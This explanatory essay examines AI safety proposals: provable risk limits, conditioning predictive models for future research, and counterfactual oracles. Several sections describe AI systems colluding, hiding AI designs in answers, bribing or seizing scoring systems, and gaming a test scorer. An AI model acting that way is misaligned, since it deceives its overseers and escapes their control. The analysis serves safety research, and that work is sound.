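If the risk of failure is at most 0.005 each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n weeks is at most 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The same formula holds without independence if the limit applies to each week whatever happened in earlier weeks. If it applies only to each week's risk averaged over all possible histories, the verifier can still add up the weekly limits, which gives a bound of 0.005n.

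| Period | Limit with independent weeks | Limit from adding up the weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 2% | 2% |
| 13 weeks | 6% | 6.5% |
| 52 weeks | 23% | 26% |
| 520 weeks (about ten years) | 93% | No useful limit |

A plan that looks safe for a month therefore has almost no guarantee of safety over the ten years in Dalrymple's game. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1% would require a weekly limit of about 1 in 52,000. Even a weekly limit of 10⁻⁴, the figure in his sample requirement, would allow a ten-year risk of about 5%.

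Uncertainty about the rival's arrival also raises the limit considerably. If the weekly chance of arrival were known to be 0.001, and the rival still made the plan fail half the time, the limit for a year would be 2.6% instead of 23%.

Renewing the proof doesn't reset the accumulated risk, but it lets the verifier use what happened in the meantime. How much this helps depends on what the range for the weekly chance means. If the weekly chance is fixed but unknown, a year without a rival is weak evidence that it is low. Such a year has a 95% chance if the weekly chance is 0.001 and a 59% chance if it is 0.01, so it favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.6. If the weekly chance may take any value in the range each week, a year without a rival is no evidence about the following week.

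### Rivals outside the limits

These figures cover only the kinds of rival that the limits describe. Suppose the verifier considered companies with their own data centres but overlooked a criminal group that steals a trained model and runs it on rented computers. Every model in the set gives such a group a probability of zero, so its worst-case probability over the set is also zero. If the group in fact has a 1% chance of appearing each week and always makes the plan fail, the true risk over a year could be as high as 54%, even though the proof of a 23% limit contains no mathematical error.

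Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that although infra-Bayesianism helps with known unknowns, which are possibilities that people can describe but can't assign a probability to, it does not solve the problem of unknown unknowns. A verifier could add a general allowance for anything overlooked, such as a 0.1% chance each week of a failure from any other cause. This would raise the limit for a year from 23% to 27%. The final figure would depend on an allowance that nobody can prove is large enough.

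Both versions of the programme's thesis also propose checking during deployment whether the model's assumptions still hold. These checks could reveal a new company that announces a product, but a secret project might produce no unusual observations until it acted.

Assumptions about the laboratory's own AI systems also limit what a proof can establish. Kolly and Segerie describe a safeguard in which several policies must agree before any action is taken. If each of three policies would approve a harmful action 1% of the time, independently of the others, all three would approve it one time in a million. If they coordinate, all three could approve it one time in a hundred. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that test agents assumed to be isolated had acted together that July. Dalrymple believed that careful design could make such cooperation very unlikely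 in large groups of AI systems, but a proof that assumes independence can't establish that the systems are independent.

### Objections to the world model

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked whether the world model would have to include every unknown software flaw. An AI might use such a flaw to tamper with the screen that shows people what it is doing, and a model that represents the computer as working correctly would not include this possibility. The commenter suggested that a possible answer is a cautious model that flags anything unusual as a possible attack. The verifier could then reject every action it can't show to be harmless, without knowing where the flaws are, but it would also reject many useful actions.

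This restricts only the laboratory's own AI, so a rival can still use any flaw it finds. To protect itself against rivals, the laboratory needs software without exploitable flaws, which is closer to what ARIA now funds. HACMS, an American military research programme, has already produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Verifying software this way has usually taken much more work as systems grow, and ARIA hopes that AI will reduce that work. The proofs also rely on assumptions about the hardware and about which attacks are possible, and they can't stop a rival from bribing an employee.

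Another objection, from Kolly and Segerie, is that it is unclear how much of human civilisation the model would need to simulate to account for how societies develop over long periods. A supporter can reply that a proof only has to set limits on what can happen, not predict who wins each election, just as the 80-decibel rule protects hearing without predicting the next song. Short deployments also shorten the period the model has to cover.

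The reply works only if somebody can justify limits that are narrow enough to be useful. Physical laws limit how loud a given loudspeaker can be, but nothing comparable limits how quickly investors might fund a new AI company. Dalrymple's criteria for early applications favour problems that scientists already understand and whose outcomes stay predictable despite small changes in the starting conditions, and an AI race fits neither criterion well. For fields such as macroeconomics and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. But a model can be free of contradictions and still leave out an important rival.

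The world model must also include the effects of its own use. Many people would review it, so rivals might learn which limits it assumes and look for ways to act just outside them. Rivals could also speed up their own work because they expect the plan to succeed.

Worst-case planning deals with part of this problem. The proof allows for every response within the limits, so the verifier doesn't need a forecast that stays correct after publication. But using the plan may change the limits themselves. If the plan alarms other governments and doubles the highest weekly chance of a new rival from 0.01 to 0.02, the limit on the risk over a year rises from 23% to 41%. A careful verifier would estimate the limits for a world in which the plan is under way. But nobody has carried out such a plan, so no data show how often new rivals appear during one.

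## Asking a predictive model for research from the future

A large language model can serve as a world model that people don't have to write by hand. It learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, and to do this well it has to capture a good deal about the people and events behind them. Some researchers have therefore proposed using one to obtain research that nobody has done yet. A laboratory would give the model the title, web address and date of a paper from 2040 and read the text it predicts.

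The usual example is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, from July 2022, credits the strategy to Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. Adam Jermyn explored an ambitious version in *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues give the fullest account in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

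### What a prompt asks for

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to footage from a camera. The "camera" is the whole process by which people write things, websites publish them and developers collect them. A prompt sets the condition that certain words appeared in the collection, and the model predicts what came next. A good predictor infers which states of the world most likely produced those words, then uses them to predict the rest of the document. For example, if the condition is that somebody discovers buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday.

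A small change to the condition can change the prediction a lot. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with an article explaining that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, after the alignment research group ARC, the model wrote an introduction to a purported full solution. They could not tell whether this was the best attempt the model could produce.

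A prompt can specify only what an observer would see, so it can't directly rule out an advanced AI. It can specify that a newspaper in 2035 reports that no such AI exists, but an AI that controlled the newspaper could have printed the same report.

A future date adds a difficulty because the model was trained only on documents from the past. It may predict what a person would write today while pretending to be in 2040. Hubinger and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-3.5, which tended to use "today" to mean the present even in a text that was supposed to come from the future. A related model often classified newspaper articles as fake when they were dated after 2022, although it had classified the same articles as real when they had earlier dates. Developers might correct this by training a model on documents in date order, so that it always has to predict later ones, or by labelling every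 training document with its true date and address.

### Who wrote the predicted paper

If the correction works, the paper from 2040 carries the same danger as the safety report from the laboratory's twentieth simulated year. An accurate prediction may reproduce what an unaligned AI would write.

In *Human Mimicry Mainly Works When We're Already Close*, John Wentworth illustrates the problem with his own blog. Suppose someone asks a model to predict one of his posts from 2050. To be useful, the prediction has to go well beyond anything he has written. But if the model generalises very well, and AI is on course to take over before 2050, it will produce what a superhuman AI pretending to be Wentworth would write. Nobody knows how wide the range is between generalising too little and generalising too much.

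Suppose the model gives a 30% probability to futures that contain advanced unaligned AI. The laboratory asks for a paper that solves a hard problem, and such a paper appears in 1% of the futures with unaligned AI and 0.05% of the others. Out of 100,000 futures, the 30,000 with unaligned AI produce 300 of these papers and the other 70,000 produce 35, so about 90% of the papers come from futures with unaligned AI.

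People may still have written some of those 300. If people in these futures also solve the problem 0.05% of the time, they account for about 15 of the papers. In that case, the AI wrote the other 285, or 85% of the total.

The same calculation in terms of odds shows why asking for better work makes things worse. The odds that a paper comes from a future with unaligned AI are

(30 / 70) × (1% / 0.05%) ≈ 8.6 to 1.

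The first factor depends on how likely unaligned AI is. The second factor compares how often the paper appears with and without unaligned AI, and this factor grows as the request becomes harder for people to meet.

| Requested document | Appears in futures with unaligned AI | Appears in other futures | Share from futures with unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary paper | 90% | 90% | 30% |
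| A solution to a hard problem | 1% | 0.05% | 90% |
| A solution to a harder problem | 0.5% | 0.005% | 98% |

Hubinger and colleagues point out that chess has already gone through this change. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

The predictive model's output can be dangerous even if the model isn't superhuman. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries to write exactly what a hostile superintelligence would write. Taking that researcher's advice would be unwise.

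In a follow-up post, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022), Jermyn identifies two ways to end up with a document written by unaligned AI. A laboratory can ask about a distant date, by which time unaligned AI may well exist, or it can ask for something so unlikely that unaligned AI becomes the best explanation for it. Many of the proposed remedies reduce one of these dangers but may increase the other.

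### Nearer dates

The simplest remedy is to ask about a date only a few years away. Jermyn suggests asking for a copy of the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, from five years in the future, or sooner if that seems too risky. If a nearer date reduced the chance of unaligned AI from 30% to 2%, the share in the hard-problem example would fall from 90% to 29%.

But people would also have less time to solve the problem. If their chance of solving it fell from 0.05% to 0.005%, the share would go back up to 80%. Choosing a near date protects a laboratory much better when it asks for next year's ordinary progress than when it asks for a breakthrough by next year.

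However, the laboratory gains only a few years of research this way. Jermyn suggests making better use of those years, for instance by adding a condition that researchers spend more time on the most important topics. The laboratory could also ask what researchers five years from now wish they had worked on instead. These conditions are mild enough that they should barely raise the chance of unaligned AI.

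### Work that people could have done

A laboratory can also ask for less ambitious research. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing requests from the most to the least plausible, measuring the quality of the output for each, and stopping when quality no longer improves. If a model can produce only a competent paper, a more impressive title won't make the paper brilliant, but it will make the model more likely to simulate an AI author.

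Modest requests remove the second factor in the odds calculation but leave the first. In the table, even an ordinary paper has a 30% chance of coming from a future with unaligned AI, so the laboratory would also need to choose a near date. If the chance of unaligned AI by that date were 2%, an ordinary paper would have a 2% chance of coming from such a future.

Keeping the method safe limits how advanced the research can be. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could safely elicit anything that a group of highly capable people could achieve in, say, five years under perfect circumstances. Only an AI could have written a document more advanced than that. They hope that research within this limit would be enough to help align the next generation of AI, but a competitor that ignored the limit could use more capable systems.

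### Futures in which AI is less likely

If the laboratory wants more time, it can add a hypothetical event that slows AI development. Hubinger and colleagues mention a disaster at chip factories, a collapse of interest in AI, and a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. The laboratory could then read what researchers would discover if the event happened.

Jermyn proposes a milder event, in which the United States bans the export of designs for AI chips. Manufacturers would need a few years to build new factories in the United States, which would delay advanced AI. His first post gave a much more extreme example, in which humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities in 2000, spends 2% of its income on alignment, and publishes a textbook with the solution in 4000.

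The follow-up drops the idea of rewriting the past, because a model might not generalise to a history that contradicts its training data. If asked about a world without an industrial revolution, the model might still predict aeroplanes because they appear so often in that data.

Choosing futures with little AI favours worlds in which AI proved hard to build, as does discarding the runs in which a rival arises. This bias matters less to a laboratory that only wants the research than to a forecaster, unless the predicted researchers were studying a kind of AI quite different from the one the laboratory has to make safe.

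A more serious cost is that each unlikely condition makes it more plausible that an unaligned AI is already at work. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% probability to a hidden unaligned AI that exists today and would fake whatever observations the laboratory specifies. The share of matching worlds that this AI controls then depends on how likely the specified event is without it:

| Chance of the event without a hidden AI | Share of matching worlds with a hidden AI |
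|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

Conditions about later events can't reduce the risk below the 0.1% starting point. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model's probabilities are what count, and the laboratory may not know them. An event the laboratory considers fairly likely might have a tiny probability in the model.

The table shows the worst case, in which the AI always knows what to fake. A real AI would not always know, and Hubinger and colleagues accept that the assumption isn't fully true. A commenter on Wentworth's post observes that a specific sequence of rainy and sunny days can be very unlikely without being suspicious. If each day has an even chance of rain, any particular 30-day sequence has a probability of about one in a billion, yet some such sequence occurs every month in an ordinary world.

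The commenter suggests specifying weather that keeps certain voters at home, so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation win. An unlikely condition like this is dangerous only if it would occur more often in a world controlled by an AI than in an ordinary one. The commenter concedes that such convenient weather might be a sign that an AI controls the weather.

Wentworth is more worried about which worlds remain once a condition has excluded an AI takeover. He measures the difficulty of avoiding takeover in bits, each of which halves the probability. A 1-in-32 chance requires 5 bits, and a one-in-a-million chance requires about 20. If the chance were one in a million, the remaining futures would mostly be strange ones, such as those in which an asteroid or a nuclear war ends civilisation first, and very few would contain researchers working for decades. Wentworth concludes that the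 method can supply only a few bits, so it works mainly if humanity was already close to succeeding.

Wentworth also distinguishes conditioning from simulating a different world. A laboratory could in principle change the model's internal workings so that it predicted researchers in a stable world without AI, even if such a world was unlikely. Researchers had begun to make simpler changes of this kind, but he did not think they could yet make one this complicated.

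### Several short steps

A single near-term request may yield too little. Jermyn proposes running many five-year predictions in parallel, each aimed at a different part of the problem. The laboratory can then combine the results without predicting further ahead.

The risk can grow with the number of requests. If each has an independent 1% chance of returning an unaligned AI's work, then 100 requests have a 63% chance of returning it at least once. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the requests may not be independent. The 1% might reflect the laboratory's uncertainty about a question that the model's predictions answer the same way every time. If so, the chance of getting an unaligned AI's work at least once stays at 1% however many requests the laboratory makes.

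Parallel requests don't help if each discovery depends on the one before. The laboratory might then tell the model that the first five years of research already exist today, and ask for the next five. Jermyn rejects this because five years of research that appeared overnight would almost certainly have come from a powerful AI.

Using the 0.1% from before, suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that people have already done the first batch of research. Once the laboratory includes that batch as a condition, a hidden AI accounts for half of the matching worlds. Adding a second, equally unlikely batch raises this share to 99.9%.

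The laboratory can still use one answer to think of a better question, as long as it doesn't present the answer to the model as existing research. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggests another alternative, which is to keep restarting one simulated researcher over the same short interval, giving it notes from earlier rounds.

### Changing the training data or the kind of author

One remedy is to train the model only on older documents and ask it about dates up to the present. Its predictions would then start from a time when a hidden AI was less likely, but the model would have less data and could not provide anything from the future.

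Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model would then never predict an AI author. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that any AI-written text left in the data would teach the model that AI authors are possible, and that an unaligned AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

Another option is to accept AI authors but make them more likely to be aligned. For example, researchers could condition the model on every major laboratory having adopted a particular safe way of building AI. A laboratory that knew of such a method could use it directly, but the prediction could still add something if the condition also included more testing and cooperation than the real world is likely to have.

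Hubinger and colleagues also considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check. They doubt this would help much, because hardly any of the work people want from a powerful AI can be expressed as such proofs.

### Careless users and imitators

Without these remedies, the predicted research will probably be dangerous to read if unaligned AI is likely to arise. It will probably be safe if unaligned AI is unlikely, but that is when the method is least needed. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that such a method would do nothing to reduce the overall risk.

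Good conditions can improve on this because the predicted researchers only have to find the answer, while people in the real world also have to put it into practice in time. For example, researchers who survived a nuclear war in a predicted future might be unable to use their discovery, but a laboratory reading about it today could.

In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (September 2022), Lucassen and colleagues judged the risk of a manipulative simulation to be "currently very low" and argued for accepting more of that risk to reduce greater ones, such as running out of time. Their judgement applied to 2022, and the probability that a hidden AI already exists should rise as AI improves.

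Other users are harder to deal with. Once one team has shown that a powerful predictive model works, others will probably build similar ones, and trying a reckless prompt takes far fewer resources than training a model. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a member of the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and receive a manipulative answer. They consider this one of the largest difficulties with the approach. The leading team would have to use its model quickly to greatly reduce the danger from everyone else.

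Predictive models could also speed up AI development, so a date that was near enough to be safe before such a model existed might no longer be. People in the predicted future would have these models too, so their research could depend on predictions of predictions, which may encourage self-fulfilling forecasts. Specifying that nobody in that future uses predictive models would avoid this, but Jermyn warns that such restraint is unlikely enough to suggest that a hidden AI is responsible.

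### Whether language models are still predictors

All of this assumes that the model predicts documents. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic tests rate highly. The adjusted model may still predict documents, with the reward acting as a condition such as "a helpful expert wrote this". Or it may have become an agent that chooses whatever output earns the most reward.

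Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and consider it plausible but uncertain. They cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues that supports it for training that penalises the model for moving away from its pre-trained probabilities. In the ideal case, the adjusted model gives each text x a probability proportional to

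p(x) × exp(r(x) / β),

where p(x) is its pre-trained probability, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the pre-trained model as the prior.

The result depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, β. Suppose there are only two possible texts, with pre-trained probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. With β at 0.5, the less likely text's probability rises to 45%. With β at 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%, and the pre-trained model's predictions of what people would write hardly affect the result.

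Even if the hypothesis is true, the laboratory may not know which condition the reward has created, because "this is a helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" could lead to the same rewards. Both conditions also specify an AI author, which the remedies are meant to avoid.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues noted that pre-training used most of the computing power, and they guessed that later fine-tuning mainly drew out abilities the model already had. *Foom & Doom 2* similarly attributes the competence of today's language models largely to imitation. But developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, including on long tasks scored by a program.

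The test agents that acted together in July 2026 broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. This looks more like pursuing a score than predicting a document, though a predictor conditioned on "an agent that scores well" might produce the same actions.

The laboratory needs to know whether the model is a predictor or an agent pursuing a goal of its own. Better conditions can make a predictor's output safer, but no choice of date or title will stop an agent from pursuing its goal. The laboratory could use the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which is closer to what the proposal assumes, but it would probably lose much of the ability that made the request worthwhile.

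### When AI already writes the research

AI systems already write some technical work. Hubinger and colleagues saw an early sign of AI authorship in 2023, when a version of GPT-3.5 ended an article it wrote about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. An accurate model of 2027 should therefore assign substantial probability to an AI author even for ordinary technical work.

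The risk can be high even if few of these authors are unaligned. Suppose that AI writes 60% of the papers at the standard the laboratory requests, and that 2% of those AI-written papers come from systems with hidden harmful aims. The chance of getting a paper from such a system is 1.2% per request, and the chance of getting at least one over 100 independent requests is about 70%. Choosing a near date does little to reduce this risk if such systems already exist.

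Widespread AI authorship can also lower the share of solutions that come from futures with unaligned AI. In the first calculation, a solution to the hard problem appeared in 0.05% of the futures without unaligned AI, because people had to find it themselves. If help from aligned AI raised that figure to 0.5%, the share of solutions from futures with unaligned AI would fall from 90% to 46%. Fewer solutions would have a human author, but an AI author would be weaker evidence of unaligned AI.

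Some laboratories may want AI authors anyway. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith considers using AI labour for this work. If laboratories adopt that plan, the condition that people did all the research themselves will become less likely every year, and so more suspicious. AI-written text will also become harder to remove from the training data, because people and AI systems edit each other's drafts. Conditioning on a trustworthy AI author may then be more realistic than conditioning on a human one, but the laboratory would have to know what makes an AI trustworthy.

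## Question-answering AIs that may relay messages from a future AI

A laboratory that can't tell whether its AI is a predictor or an agent with its own goals could assume it is an agent and restrict it to answering questions. Researchers call such an AI an oracle (unrelated to the reflective oracles of game theory). An oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would get it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward would then always give such an answer.

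### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main remedy is the counterfactual oracle. After it answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the laboratory gives it a reward of zero and switches it off, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, say 1% of the time, there is an erasure event. An automated system hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer against it. The oracle's reward is

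R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the laboratory asked about, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)².

Only erasures count towards the reward, so the best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't change F, so

E(F | erasure, o) = E(F | erasure).

The oracle therefore gains no reward by manipulating people, because its reward is already fixed at zero if they read the answer, and an unread answer can't influence them. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system.

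The oracle's answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, which may differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for those people read. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the scoring doesn't reward the oracle for finding it.

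After an erasure, the laboratory also has to find the answer itself so that the oracle's answer can be scored. If it asked whether a medical treatment works, for example, it has to test the treatment. It also must not put the same question to another oracle, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

### A message from the world with the erasure

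In a 2019 post called *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. An entrant with the username cousin_it suggested a very general question. The laboratory commits that, if an erasure occurs, its staff will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If there is no erasure, the staff can read a week's worth of scientific results or disaster warnings in advance.

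The same entry warned that during that week, in the world with the erasure, an unaligned AI might take over and write the message itself. An accurate oracle would then deliver the AI's text to the present. The predicted paper from 2040 carried a similar risk, but here the AI may know that an oracle is predicting its words and write them for the oracle's readers.

How often such a text would appear depends on how the oracle chooses among possible messages. If unaligned AI takes over in 1% of weeks and the oracle samples messages in proportion to their probability, about one answer in a hundred would come from an AI. Asking for the most likely message could be much worse. Human staff might write any of billions of slightly different messages, each with a tiny probability. If the AI always wrote the same text, that text would have a probability of 1%, making it the most likely message and the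 one the oracle would return.

Armstrong's analysis adds that the future AI could bribe the oracle. The scoring system holds the hidden answer, so an AI that takes over could read it and make the outcome match, or seize the scoring system and give the oracle full marks. The second equation above then fails, because somebody does read the answer. The AI would reward the oracle only if the answer contained something that would lead people to build the AI sooner, perhaps hidden in the last digits of a price forecast.

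### Why the future AI might refuse

An AI that arises after an erasure gains nothing in its own world by writing to the past, because nobody there read the oracle's answer. It has to spend effort on the message, and perhaps on keeping some price at the level the oracle predicted. The benefit goes to an AI in a different course of events, where no erasure happened.

Wei Dai, another entrant, pointed out that the AI would therefore have to accept a bargain like counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor of people's choices tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average.

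Suppose helping the oracle costs the AI an amount c, an earlier start is worth g to it, and erasures occur 1% of the time. An AI that judges policies from before the random draw would value helping at

0.99g − 0.01c,

which is positive if g is more than about 1% of c. Making erasures rarer would make the bargain even more attractive. But an AI that considers only the consequences in its own world sees a loss of c and refuses.

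If every such AI refuses, none will bribe the oracle or address a message to its readers. The oracle may still predict a text that one of these AIs wrote for its own purposes, such as a false report to keep its staff calm. That text would be useless and might do harm by accident, but the AI wouldn't have designed it to bring about the AI's own existence. Armstrong lists making future AIs purely forward-looking as one remedy, though the laboratory has little control over how a rival builds its AI.

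The contest entry and the comments below it concluded that people should never use oracles that give long answers. Wei Dai thought this was too absolute, because such an oracle might sometimes be the best option available.

### How a chain of oracles reaches further back

Armstrong's analysis shows how a series of oracles could defeat a laboratory's precaution of asking only about the next few days. He calls this flaw the "bucket chain", and in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) he awarded cousin_it $150 for finding it.

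Suppose an unaligned AI will arise on Friday if no oracle interferes, and the laboratory asks a new oracle each day about events two days later. Thursday's oracle predicts Saturday's events. If an erasure hides its answer, the AI arises on Friday and controls what happens on Saturday, so it can reward the oracle. The oracle therefore has a reason to give an answer that would lead readers to build the AI on Thursday.

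Wednesday's oracle considers what happens if an erasure hides its own answer. Thursday's answer will probably still reach its readers, so the AI will arise on Thursday, before the Friday that Wednesday's oracle is predicting. Wednesday's oracle now has the same reason to help, and so on backwards:

| Oracle asked on | Day it predicts | AI arises after an erasure | AI arises if people read the answer |
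|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | Saturday | Friday | Thursday |
| Wednesday | Friday | Thursday | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Thursday | Wednesday | Tuesday |

Each answer has to lead to an AI being built before the previous oracle's prediction horizon ends. Nobody could build an AI in a day from a few hidden digits, so a real chain would need longer horizons and longer answers. Each AI in turn would also have to accept the bargain.

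If those conditions hold, a short horizon gives little protection. If unaligned AI has a 1% chance of arising each month without any help from oracles, a single oracle with a one-month horizon is exposed to that 1% risk. But in an unbroken chain of such oracles over ten years, the first oracle is exposed to any unaligned AI that arises in that period, and the chance that one does is about 70%.

### Breaking the chain

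Armstrong suggests scoring an oracle only if its own answer and those of all other oracles that answer within its prediction horizon go unread. Wednesday's oracle would then predict a world in which nobody reads Thursday's answer, so the AI wouldn't arise early. But if ten oracles each had an independent 1% chance of erasure, all ten would be erased only once in 10²⁰ attempts, so their owners would need to share a single random draw. They would also need to agree on which systems count as oracles. Rubi and Johannes observe in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, so any dividing line will be somewhat arbitrary. The answers would also become less accurate as people came to rely on oracles, because each answer would describe a world suddenly without them.

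The discussion below cousin_it's entry in *Contest* produced a simpler rule. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle with an N-day horizon, everyone stops using oracles for N days. This removes the next link in the chain, and people can use oracles freely the rest of the time. If a laboratory asks one question a day about the next 30 days, with a 1% chance of erasure, it would spend about 23% of its time paused, or about 78% with a one-year horizon. One suggestion in the discussion is to use insurance to compensate users during these pauses. The rule doesn't protect against an AI that arises during the pause, and a rival that ignored the rule could supply the missing link.

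Horizons of only a few minutes would make a chain much harder to sustain, because an AI would have to arise, take over and reward the oracle within that time. Armstrong argues that oracles with shorter horizons can safely give longer answers. But a forecast of the next ten minutes contains hardly any new research, which removes most of the reason for wanting long answers. Oracle users could also agree on a date that no oracle's prediction horizon may cover. No message from after that date could then reach the oracles before it, though an AI that arose earlier could still send one.

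Another of Armstrong's remedies is to shut the oracle down and cancel its whole reward if a takeover seems imminent. Suppose the oracle earns points for predictions over a year, and the points available halve each month. An AI that takes over halfway through can offer the oracle at most the last six months' points, about 1.5% of the total. The deal would be bad for the oracle if it carried more than about a 1.5% risk of losing everything. To prevent the shutdown, the AI would have to defeat a system that the laboratory had designed in advance. Such a system may be easier to defend against an outside AI than against the oracle it controls.

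### Deals between two oracles

The chain can only bring forward an AI that was going to arise anyway. Armstrong, prompted by cousin_it, realised that two oracles together might create one that otherwise wouldn't arise. Each cares only about the cases in which its own answer goes unread, and in most of those cases people still read the other's answer. Each oracle's answer could therefore hide the design of an AI that would reward the other oracle.

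For example, give each oracle an independent 1% chance of erasure. An honest answer scores 0.80 on average, and one with a hidden design scores 0.79. If people read a design and build the AI, it gives 1 to an oracle that also hid a design and 0 to one that didn't. The first oracle's expected scores, given that its own answer goes unread, are then:

| First oracle's answer | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle hides a design |
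|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Hides a design | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Each oracle does best by copying the other, and both do best if both hide designs. Whether they reach that outcome depends partly on their decision theories, the rules they use to choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause and treats the other agent's choice as independent. Armstrong judges a group of causal oracles safe, but with these scores, a causal oracle stays honest only if it expects the other to be honest.

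Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Two FDT oracles can therefore both choose to hide designs, each expecting the other to do the same. One FDT oracle may be enough if a causal oracle can read its code. If the FDT oracle commits to hiding a design, the causal oracle will hide one too, because 1.00 is better than 0.01. So a laboratory that builds a causal oracle is not safe if another group builds an FDT one.

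Armstrong proposes a hybrid called anti-FDT. An anti-FDT oracle first works out what the other oracle would do if the anti-FDT oracle gave some harmless default answer. It then chooses its best reply, treating the other's answer as fixed. If the default is honest, the other oracle's best reply is to be honest, so the anti-FDT oracle is also honest. Armstrong expects this to work when an anti-FDT oracle faces causal oracles, or when all but one of a group use anti-FDT.

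The hybrid is less reliable against an oracle that pretends its choice was never open to change, because the hybrid would have to recognise that the other oracle had committed to hiding designs only to force a deal. The hybrid can also mispredict the other oracle, which may be responding to the hybrid's actual answer rather than the default. And it would tend to design successors that don't use anti-FDT, since those successors could make profitable deals.

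A commenter on Armstrong's post describes a similar failure that involves no bargaining. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Suppose both oracles' predictions encode the design of the same AI. In the world without the crop oracle, people build the AI from the predicted share prices, and the AI then manipulates the harvests so that the yields encode its design. The crop oracle's prediction is therefore accurate, and by the same reasoning so is the share-price oracle's. Changing either oracle's decision theory wouldn't help, because neither is making a deal. The commenter suggests having each oracle assume that all similar predictors output nothing, but how to decide which predictors count as similar is unsolved.

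### Limiting the influence of a few messages

Another contest entry is meant to limit the effect of messages from an unaligned AI, on the assumption that some will occur. After an erasure, people write a message to the past, as in cousin_it's proposal. The oracle predicts a probability for each possible message, and a program draws a hundred messages from this distribution without showing them to anyone. In the entry's example, ten of the hundred come from unaligned AIs that cooperate with one another. People see only the answer to a question about the whole set, such as how many of the messages a simple text-processing program classifies as panicked.

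The program adds random noise to this answer using differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics, such as those from medical records, without revealing much about any one person. With this noise, replacing a single message changes the probability of each possible answer by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 1.01, replacing all ten AI messages changes each probability by at most a factor of 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.10.

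This protection makes the count much less accurate. With a factor of 1.01 and the standard form of noise, the count would be wrong by about 100 messages on average, as many as the sample contains. The entry also suggests a looser limit, under which the ten messages together can at most double the probability of any answer. This gives the AIs at most one bit of influence and reduces the average error to about 14 messages. That is accurate enough to tell widespread panic from calm, but not to detect a small increase. A larger sample wouldn't help if a tenth of it still came from unaligned AIs, because the noise would have to grow in proportion.

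A yes-or-no question about the distribution itself can be more precise. Suppose unaligned AI has a 1% chance of arising within the month, and the laboratory asks whether the probability of a "yes, this research pays off" message is above 20%. AI-written messages can change that probability by at most one percentage point. If the answer is yes, the probability without unaligned AI must be at least 19%; otherwise it is at most about 20%. An AI can therefore change the answer only when the probability without unaligned AI is close to 20%.

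Either way, the laboratory never sees a message, so it can't use this method to obtain a proof or a research paper. Another entrant objected that the method would rule out every use they had proposed.

### Discarding worlds that contain an AI

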